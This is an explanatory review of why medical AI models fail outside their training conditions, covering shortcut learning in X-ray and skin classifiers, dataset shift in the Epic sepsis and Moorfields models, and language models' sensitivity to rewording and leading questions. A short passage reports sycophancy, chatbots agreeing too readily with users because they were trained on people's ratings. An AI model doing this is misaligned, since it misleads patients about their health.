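The model's design made a shortcut more likely. To save time, the team shrank each image to 299 × 299 pixels and reduced it to ten summary numbers, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. Only 572 of the training images showed a fracture. A model can learn the disease itself if its data and design allow it. The Adelaide model kept its AUROC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues matched its test patients, although the researchers had fewer details to match on. Its developers had used about twice as many images, with a higher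 share of fractures, and had first cropped each one to the hip joint at much higher resolution.

A shortcut can also mislead a doctor even when the model's answer is right. A radiologist who knows that a patient has just fallen may treat the model's score as separate evidence, although the score already partly reflects the fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting by combining the image score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This approach had an AUROC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model that learned from both together.

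Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that a model can use the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue for pneumonia. They trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the NIH, where 1.2% did. A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the test images from each site.

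Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, using no other information, gave an AUROC of 0.861. This works because about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. The trained model reached 0.931 on the two hospitals' images combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, where the hospital can't help distinguish images with pneumonia from those without it.

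The team then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the model's AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. This is strong evidence of a shortcut because the team changed only how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

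Using data from one hospital may not solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later inspected the images.

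An extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their other X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach with 408 COVID-19 images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH images without the disease. Their DenseNet-121 models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. Models trained on the Spanish images also had it when tested on the first set, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

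DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both sets, a model that uses it will do well on both.

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with ink before removing it, so a classifier trained on skin images may learn to associate ink with melanoma. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier research in which a network rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when they had ink marks beside them, which significantly lowered its specificity. Such errors could lead to unneeded biopsies.

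### What heat maps can and cannot show

A heat map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's answer. The maps that DeGrave and colleagues made for their COVID-19 models sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the markers that label a patient's left or right side.

The team then tested whether these features mattered by swapping the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker typical of the other images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. The edits are better evidence than the maps because they show that changing the marker changes the prediction.

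A heat map shows which parts of an image a model found useful, but not what information it found there. A bright patch over the lungs might reflect pneumonia or the way a particular scanner renders lung tissue. Zech and colleagues' heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but a model could still have recognised the hospital with the token covered. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

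Some shortcuts have no particular location in an image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect one kind of shortcut at a time. It found that sharpness and contrast differed between the images with and without COVID-19 in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. If a model relied on the sharpness of the lungs, its heat map would highlight the lungs and look reassuring.

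### The chest drain in 2026

Newer models may still use the drain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and written reports. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at successive depths to see what the network could predict at each one. They trained the probes on 69,625 of the NIH X-rays. The last probe detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without.

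The difference of 0.028 does not show that the shortcut has almost gone, even though it is far smaller than the 0.17 of 2019. Pedersen and colleagues also split the images without a collapsed lung by whether they showed a drain, and comparing images with the same drain label removes most of the advantage that a drain could give. The drain labels for the images without a collapsed lung were also unreliable, because software had produced them. Of five images the team examined by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

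The probes' confidence in images with a collapsed lung rose sharply in the later layers, where earlier experiments had found the effects of small artificial marks. It rose whether or not the image showed a drain. Pedersen and colleagues took the rise as a sign of a drain shortcut, but the network may have been recognising the disease. The study gives clearer evidence that the last probe was overconfident, with or without a drain. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a comparison in which six related models, including MedCLIP, all did better on X-rays with drains.

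### Training methods against shortcuts

Developers who know what the shortcut is can weaken its link to the label. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested this on chest X-rays with and without fluid around the lungs. They selected training images so that a patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, then reversed the pattern in one test set. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.46 on the reversed set, slightly worse than guessing.

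The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often during training. This raised the AUROC to 0.84. Feature disentanglement goes further by splitting the network's internal features into two groups, *z*₁ for the disease and *z*₂ for the shortcut, and penalising any overlap:

total loss = classification loss + λ · *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

*D* measures how strongly the two groups depend on each other, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The most consistent method combined rebalancing with a version of *D* called distance correlation. It reached 0.85 on the X-rays, so rebalancing alone provided nearly all of the benefit there. On retinal scans with an artificial filter pattern as the shortcut, ordinary training gave 0.74, rebalancing 0.90 and the combination 0.98. Performance on the standard X-ray test set also improved, with the AUROC rising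 from 0.79 to 0.88.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes how a small set of clean images can guide training on a larger, flawed set. The researchers trained a teacher network on 20% of the images, which had no artificial shortcut, and then trained a student network on the rest. The student had to match both the labels and the teacher's predictions at several depths, a method called knowledge distillation.

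In one test, every training X-ray with a collapsed lung had a small square in the same place. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training found all collapsed lungs in test images with the square and none in those without it, a difference in sensitivity of 100 percentage points. Distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher model, cut the difference to 7.9 points. When the shortcut was faint noise across the whole image, distillation cut the difference from 100 points to 37.7. Matching only the teacher's final answers worked much less well.

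The teacher can be trained on few images, but almost none of them can contain the misleading cue. A teacher trained on just 56 skin photographs reduced the bias substantially. In the X-ray tests, however, the student performed noticeably worse if even 5% of the teacher's images with a collapsed lung contained the noise or the fixed square. Networks tend to learn the easiest cues first, so Boland and colleagues advise starting by removing obvious ones, such as treatment devices and hospital logos.

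Both approaches therefore depend on someone knowing roughly what to look for. Müller and Berens needed a label for the shortcut on every training image, and Boland and colleagues needed people to choose images without it. Their "clean" X-rays had no artificial squares or noise but could still have contained real chest drains. Just Train Twice, an older method that Boland and colleagues used for comparison, needs no such labels because it gives extra weight to cases that a first model got wrong. But when the fixed square matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images, the difference in sensitivity was 94.6 points with Just Train Twice and 91.2 with ordinary training.

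Müller and Berens warn that removing one shortcut may also lead a model to use another, and they tested only one at a time. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses an earlier step, identifying which groups a model might fail. It proposes CAPRA, a method for doing this when the records that would define those groups are missing, so that developers can then use training methods that protect known groups.

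## What happens when the hospital, the equipment or the patients change?

Training methods can weaken a shortcut that developers know about. But a model with no obvious shortcut can still fail when the data it meets in use differ from its training data. This distribution shift takes three main forms:

- The inputs change. For example, a new scanner makes the same eye look different.
- The condition becomes more or less common. A model built when kidney injury was frequent may raise more false alarms once it is rarer.
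- The link between findings and outcome changes. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A positive troponin test used to mean a heart attack almost every time, but newer, more sensitive tests are also positive in other conditions.

### A new eye scanner

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built to read three-dimensional scans of the retina. One network turns the scan into a map of tissue types. A second network uses the map to recommend an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

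The system's recommendations were wrong for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned with the type of machine used in training. The best two of eight human experts had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the scans. On 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's machine, the system's error rate was 46.6%. The mapping network had treated the unfamiliar appearance of the tissue as extra layers of retina. Five retina specialists made errors on 1.7% to 3.4% of the same 116 patients, although they also had photographs and clinical notes.

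To fix the problem, the team labelled tissue by hand in 152 scans from the new machine and retrained only the mapping network. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients. The second network needed no new training because it does not take the raw scan as input. On a third make of scanner, the original system's error rate was 16.4%, so the loss of accuracy depended on how different the new images were. All the scans came from Moorfields sites in and around London, so the study tested a change of equipment but not a move to another health system.

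New software can also change a model's inputs. In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when the hospital switched its data management software. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently.

### A rarer disease

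When a condition becomes rarer, a larger share of a model's alerts are false, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The screening model in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The table shows its results for 1,000 patients at two levels of prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
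| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 16 |
| False flags | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170 (47%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

The general formula, with *p* for prevalence, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

If prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, the number of false alarms staff investigate for each real case rises from about one to about six. The AUROC stays the same because it measures only how the model ranks patients, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would miss this increase.

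The model's stated probabilities also become too high. If only the prevalence has changed, the correct odds for each patient are the old odds multiplied by (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.10/0.90), or about 0.18. If the model gives a patient a 50% risk, the stated odds are 1, so the correct odds are about 0.18 and the real risk is about 16%. A hospital that knows the new prevalence can make this correction without retraining the model.

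Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function during a hospital stay. According to Challen and colleagues, false positives increased as the condition became less common in later years. Davis's dissertation, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found that all the methods continued to rank patients well but became less well calibrated. Neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, drifted less than the simpler regression models. Davis and colleagues advise updating models when their performance starts to drift rapidly, not just every year or two.

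Moving a model to another hospital can also worsen its calibration. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) tested a thyroid cancer model at a second hospital. The model's AUROC was close to 0.90, but the outcome occurred in only about 61 patients for every 100 predicted.

### Findings that change their meaning

Correcting for prevalence does not help if the same finding or diagnosis now describes different patients. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of heart disease in England in which predicted risks became less accurate over time, probably because more people were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. They also report that when US authorities introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, while the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. This happened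 because hospitals were applying the label to more patients, including less severely ill ones, not because infections had suddenly become so common.

Moving a model to a new hospital often involves several kinds of shift at once. One model that predicted rheumatoid arthritis outcomes had an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients. A change in prevalence alone would not affect the AUROC, so something else must have differed too, such as the mix of patients or the way staff recorded their data.

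### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on three health systems.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model's AUROC was only 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only about 12% of the stays with alerts involved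 sepsis.

The alerts could have helped most when doctors had not given antibiotics promptly. The model identified 183 such patients, 7% of all patients with sepsis. The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly gives this 7% as the share of all sepsis cases that the model detected.

Distribution shift explains at most part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, because the two also defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria as well. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

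Epic responded that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would miss more cases and would not change the AUROC. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests of the model with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

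In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust, or fine-tune, using their own past records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025.

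| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value when sensitivity is 60% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site, but it still produced many false alarms. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to detect 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. The comparison left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

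Every site had fine-tuned version 2, and Epic had also changed the type of model, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from local training.

The definition of sepsis affects a model's measured performance even when the hospital and model stay the same. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in 2024 without showing the scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions the team used. Comparing AUROCs from studies with different definitions can therefore be misleading. The comparison of Epic's two versions avoids this problem because it used the same patients and definition for both.

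### Schizophrenia models that failed on other trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) tested whether models could predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve on medication. The data came from five international trials in which 1,513 patients received either an antipsychotic drug or a placebo. The models used up to 217 facts about each patient at the start, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict remission after four weeks.

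The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.50.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same patients used to build the model | 0.72 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| Model built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 |

Two-thirds of the drop in performance occurred within the original trial, although the headline result is that models succeeded within a trial and failed outside it. Performance fell from 0.72 on the training cases to 0.60 on held-out patients from the same trial because of overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training cases. Moving to another trial lowered it further, to 0.54. Only three of the five models did better than chance on held-out patients from the same trial.

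The result is still troubling because these trials had similar designs and used the same symptom scale, while ordinary clinics differ much more. Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations: the patients differed, the data lacked important facts such as social circumstances, or outcomes depended on details of each trial. A random forest also failed to transfer, so the choice of algorithm was probably not the cause. But response to treatment for this disease is hard to predict from any data now available, and the study does not show that models for reading scans would do as badly.

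### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models can have the same test score but respond differently to a new setting. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification, because the training data and test score do not determine which of several equally high-scoring models the developer gets.

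Suppose a hospital repeats a blood test whenever the first result is abnormal, and never otherwise. Let *a* be 1 if the first result is abnormal and *b* be 1 if staff repeated the test. A model calculates

score = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*

In this hospital *a* always equals *b*, so a patient's score is the same under every model with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. Evaluating these models on the hospital's own patients therefore can't distinguish them. If another hospital repeats the test for everyone, a model with *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0 works as before, but one with *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1 flags every patient.

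The model a developer gets can depend partly on chance. Neural networks usually start training with random numbers, and Challen and colleagues note that some algorithms can produce different decisions even when trained in identical circumstances.

Disagreement between copies of a model could warn a hospital that an input is unfamiliar. De Fauw and colleagues trained five copies of the mapping network in the Moorfields system. On scans from the familiar machine, the copies agreed wherever the image was clear, but on scans from the new machine they produced five very different maps. However, copies that had all learned the same shortcut might agree on the wrong answer.

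### How a model changes the records

A hospital can update a model with recent patient data, but the model may already have influenced those data. Suppose it correctly flags 100 patients who would die without extra care, and the extra care saves 20 of them. Anyone checking the model against the hospital's records would count those 20 survivors as false alarms, although the model had helped to save them. A model retrained on these records would underestimate how dangerous the same warning signs are.

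A prediction can also appear correct because doctors acted on it. Challen and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a poor outlook for some cancer patients. If doctors therefore give these patients palliative care instead of trying to cure them, more of them die, as the model predicted.

Sepsis alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the 2026 comparison of Epic's two versions, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, in which case the patient is more likely to be counted as having sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect and found that the sepsis rate had not changed significantly after the hospitals introduced version 2. But the hospitals had already been using version 1, whose alerts may have affected the earlier rate too.

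*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) used intensive care records from Boston to simulate the effect of retraining a model that predicts deaths. The simulation assumed that staff prevented 5% of the deaths the model correctly predicted, and those patients' outcomes were changed in the data. The threshold was set for a sensitivity of 90%. After one round of retraining, specificity was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for a model whose predictions had not affected anyone. Averaged over all rounds, the difference was smaller (0.48 compared with 0.60).

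The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients correctly rated as low-risk died because staff paid them less attention. This assumption could explain part of the drop, because catching deaths among patients who look healthy requires a lower threshold. The direction of the effect therefore matters more than the exact figures.

Using one model can also make data less useful for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a tool that prevented some kidney injuries and, as a result, some deaths. A later model for predicting death then became less specific. Its performance did not fully recover when they recorded which patients had received care because of a prediction, or when they left those patients out of the training data.

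### The dispute over external validation

Many researchers treat external validation as the main safeguard against these failures. The subtitle of *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), a commentary published with the Michigan study, includes the phrase "the importance of external validation". Chekroud and colleagues call testing on different clinical samples an essential step in developing a model.

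*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that external validation does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere or be useful. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they represent the hospitals that will use the model. A good result applies only to one group of patients, in one place and at one time. An AUROC also does not show whether the model's advice improves care or reduces costs.

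They also question whether a model should work equally well everywhere. Many models use "operational inputs", such as the tests staff ordered, and these reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill the patient is. They write that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, then keep testing and updating it.

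The second version of the Epic model supports the case for local testing, because its accuracy and best threshold varied between sites even after fine-tuning. It also makes sense to repeat the tests. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Calibration worsened in all four, often before any detectable change in how well they ranked patients. The decline was more closely linked to missing or delayed data than to changes in the patients. The paper does not name the systems, which makes the findings hard to check.

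Local validation is expensive because every hospital needs suitable records, reliable labels and staff who can analyse them. Small hospitals also have few cases. The two smallest in the Mass General Brigham study, both rural "critical access" hospitals, had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. If a model found 40 of a hospital's 50 cases, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 91%, so the hospital could easily miss a real drop of ten percentage points.

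Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can help adapt a model. They cite a general model of patient deterioration that developers adapted to COVID-19 using data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. But proving a model safe takes more evidence than adapting it. A hospital that keeps retraining its model also faces the feedback problem that Vaid and colleagues simulated. Testing a model before staff see its output avoids that problem at first, but not once the model is in use. The four health systems that compared Epic's two versions relied on the alerts for patient care, so they could not switch them off for a cleaner test.

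External validation costs less overall because one good study can inform many hospitals, and it provides an independent check on the developer's claims. A good result at one outside hospital does not show that a model will work at the next, but a bad result, such as Michigan's, gives every other hospital a strong reason not to rely on the developer's figures.

Youssef and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that external validation may not be necessary. External validation can rule out poor models before hundreds of hospitals spend money on testing them. Local validation can then show whether a model that passes suits a particular hospital and what threshold it needs there. But their point about usefulness also applies to local tests, because a model can remain accurate but stop helping patients if staff no longer act on its alerts, as Fosset and colleagues point out.

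## Are medical chatbots and other large language models brittle too?

Language models can be brittle in the same two ways as classifiers and risk predictors. They may change a correct answer when someone rewords the question, or repeat an answer after the facts have changed. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. These people describe their symptoms in different ways, and nobody can standardise their wording as a hospital can standardise its scanners.

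### Why wording affects the answer

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to give every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Every word of the question can affect the scores, even words with no medical meaning.

Rewording a question is most likely to change a model's answer when the top options have similar scores, just as a classifier's decision is easiest to reverse near its threshold. Suppose a model is choosing between options A and C in an exam question, and their scores are 2.0 and 1.8. The probability of A is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.8), or about 55%. If a rewording raises the score of C by 0.3, the probability of A drops to about 48%, making C the more likely answer. If A had started with a score of 6.0, the same rewording would make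 no practical difference.

Many chatbots also choose tokens partly at random, in proportion to their probabilities. The model in the example would then answer A in 55% of runs and C in 45%, so two runs with identical wording would agree about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). A test of rewording therefore also needs to measure how often answers change when the wording stays the same.

Tone can matter because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model's habit of agreeing too readily *sycophancy*. Format matters too, because a multiple-choice question lists possible diagnoses, and even the wrong ones may contain clues that a chatbot doesn't get when a patient just types in a symptom.

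*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, changed its answer when an exam question was reworded. The question was about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. The model chose option A and gave its confidence as 85. It was then given three rewordings, which it had written itself, and chose A again for two of them but C for the third. The third, however, replaced the small jaw and cleft palate with the phrase "distinct facial features". A doctor might also have found this vaguer description harder, so the changed answer may not be a sign of brittleness.

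### Questions that need an image

In September 2025, researchers published stress tests of models that accept both images and text. Most of the questions came from the medical journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

The first test removed the images. The accuracy of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, dropped from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions and from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions. Clinicians who reviewed the sets found that many JAMA questions could be answered from the text alone, which mostly explains the small drop on JAMA.

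For the second test, the team picked 175 NEJM questions that require the image. Guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time. The table also includes the fifth test, in which the team replaced the image with one that made a different option correct.

| Model | Image present | Image removed | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
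| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

GPT-4o scored worst without the image because it often refused to answer. Refusing was the best response for a patient, since the other models gave a diagnosis without the image and were wrong more than 60% of the time.

Their scores without images were still well above 20%, so the text must have helped them. The third and fourth tests were meant to find out how. Without images, shuffling the options reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0%, or ten fewer correct answers, which suggests that it made some use of the order. With images, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9% after shuffling, and only one of the five models, o4-mini, did worse, by 3.4 percentage points. The order of the options therefore poses little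 risk to a user who supplies the image.

In the fourth test, the team replaced the wrong options with other plausible ones. After they had replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without images was 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing. The original wrong options may have been giving the answer away. But the replacements also raised its accuracy with images to 90.9%, so the new options were much easier to rule out with the image. They may have fitted the text well and the image badly, which would explain both results.

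When GPT-5 answered without images, replacing one wrong option with "unknown" raised its accuracy to 42.9%. The team suspected that models were exploiting patterns in the options. A simpler explanation is that ruling out "unknown" leaves four options instead of five, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%.

The image swap is the most worrying of these tests because it checks for under-sensitivity. The image and the correct answer changed while the question and options stayed the same, and GPT-5's accuracy fell by 31.7 points. Its training data may have included the published questions, so it could have linked a familiar picture or text to a familiar answer. However, the swapped images may have been harder to read, and the unchanged text may still have favoured the old diagnosis, so a doctor's accuracy might also have dropped. GPT-5 still scored 51.7% on the swapped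 images, far above guessing, so it was using them to some extent.

The researchers also read the models' written explanations and found that some correct answers came with faulty logic or descriptions of features that the image did not contain. When a model misread an image at the start, its reasoning often reinforced the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on the NEJM questions for every model except o4-mini.

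Specialist models can ignore images too. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pathology slides. SlideChat did as well with no slide, or with the wrong patient's slide, as with the right one, and WSI-LLaVA did only slightly worse without the right slide. Always choosing the most common answer letter would have scored 40.7% on these questions. A high score on such a test may be very weak evidence that a model can read a slide.

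A model that does well on text may still do poorly on images. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, an August 2026 study of low back pain, ten models answered 88.4% of 1,816 text items correctly but did poorly when they had to diagnose from images alone. The image test was small and exploratory.

### Rewording compared with doctors

Doctors also respond to how a patient talks, so a model's changed answer is stronger evidence of brittleness if doctors reading the same text did not change theirs. The September 2026 benchmark by Gourabathina and colleagues allows that comparison. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, made 7,356 assessments. The cases included patients' posts on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, summaries of cancer patients, and skin cases in the style of US licensing exams.

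As described earlier, when the doctors' majority view stayed the same after a case was rewritten, the doctors' accuracy barely changed but the models' accuracy fell. How much it fell depended on the model and the decision. DeepSeek-R1-32B did worst on whether a patient needed a test or referral, losing 19.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.3 points on whether the patient needed a visit. Llama-3.3-70B was about as stable as GPT-4o overall, and MedGemma-27B lost only 1.3 points.

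The method partly guarantees the doctors' good result. The study kept only cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same, which removed most of the cases where they changed their minds, so their average could not move far. Their majority answer on the original case also served as the correct answer, which favours doctors over models in any comparison of accuracy. But neither problem explains why some models changed their advice so often when most doctors did not, or why DeepSeek lost about four times as much as GPT-4o.

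GPT-4o rewrote the cases, so they may not resemble the way anxious or hesitant patients really write. But physicians read the altered text, which is a stronger check than many studies make. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review from May 2026, found that clinical experts took part in only 58% of the studies it covered. About half of the studies used misleading prompts, which add confusing or contradictory information to a believable case. Only 12% varied the clinical context to check whether the answers stayed consistent.

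Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so Gourabathina and colleagues also separated errors into two kinds:

- **Harm** is unsafe advice, chiefly withholding care that the patient needs. If the doctors' majority wants to see a patient with chest pain and the model advises staying at home, the error counts as harm.
- **Overburden** is advice to seek care that the patient doesn't need. If the majority thinks a patient can treat a mild rash at home and the model recommends a clinic visit, the error counts as overburden.

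The doctors had low rates of both. Most models had higher overburden rates than the doctors, and rewriting the case often raised them further. A health service that installed such a model to reduce demand could end up with more appointments and tests.

Other models made more dangerous errors. On the self-care question, Qwen2.5-32B had less overburden than several other models but much more harm after some kinds of rewriting. DeepSeek-R1-32B often had high rates of both when deciding on visits and tests. A ten-point drop in accuracy could therefore mean ten more wasted appointments per 100 patients, or ten more patients who don't get the care they need.

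### Leading questions and unreliable patients

A patient may also ask a question in a way that suggests the answer. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes how a model interprets medical evidence. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment positively or negatively, as in "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?". Both forms came with the same trials, so the model should have drawn the same conclusion. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer by whether it said that the treatment raised, lowered or did not change the medical outcome, or that the evidence was uncertain.

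When a model answered the same positively framed question twice, its conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when one question was framed positively and the other negatively. The framing therefore had a real but small effect of 4.2 percentage points. The other 23.8 points of disagreement occurred even with identical wording, because of randomness in the answers and perhaps mistakes by the judging model. Without the repeated question, a researcher might have attributed all 28 points to the framing.

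The effect was larger in conversations. Yun and colleagues wrote four-turn exchanges in which the user mentions a friend's experience and online testimonials, asks for reassurance, and then announces a decision. Agreement was 78.4% between two positive conversations and 70.7% between a positive and a negative one. That difference of 7.7 points was larger than the 3.0 points for single questions. It grew as the conversation went on for most models, but not for GPT-5.1.

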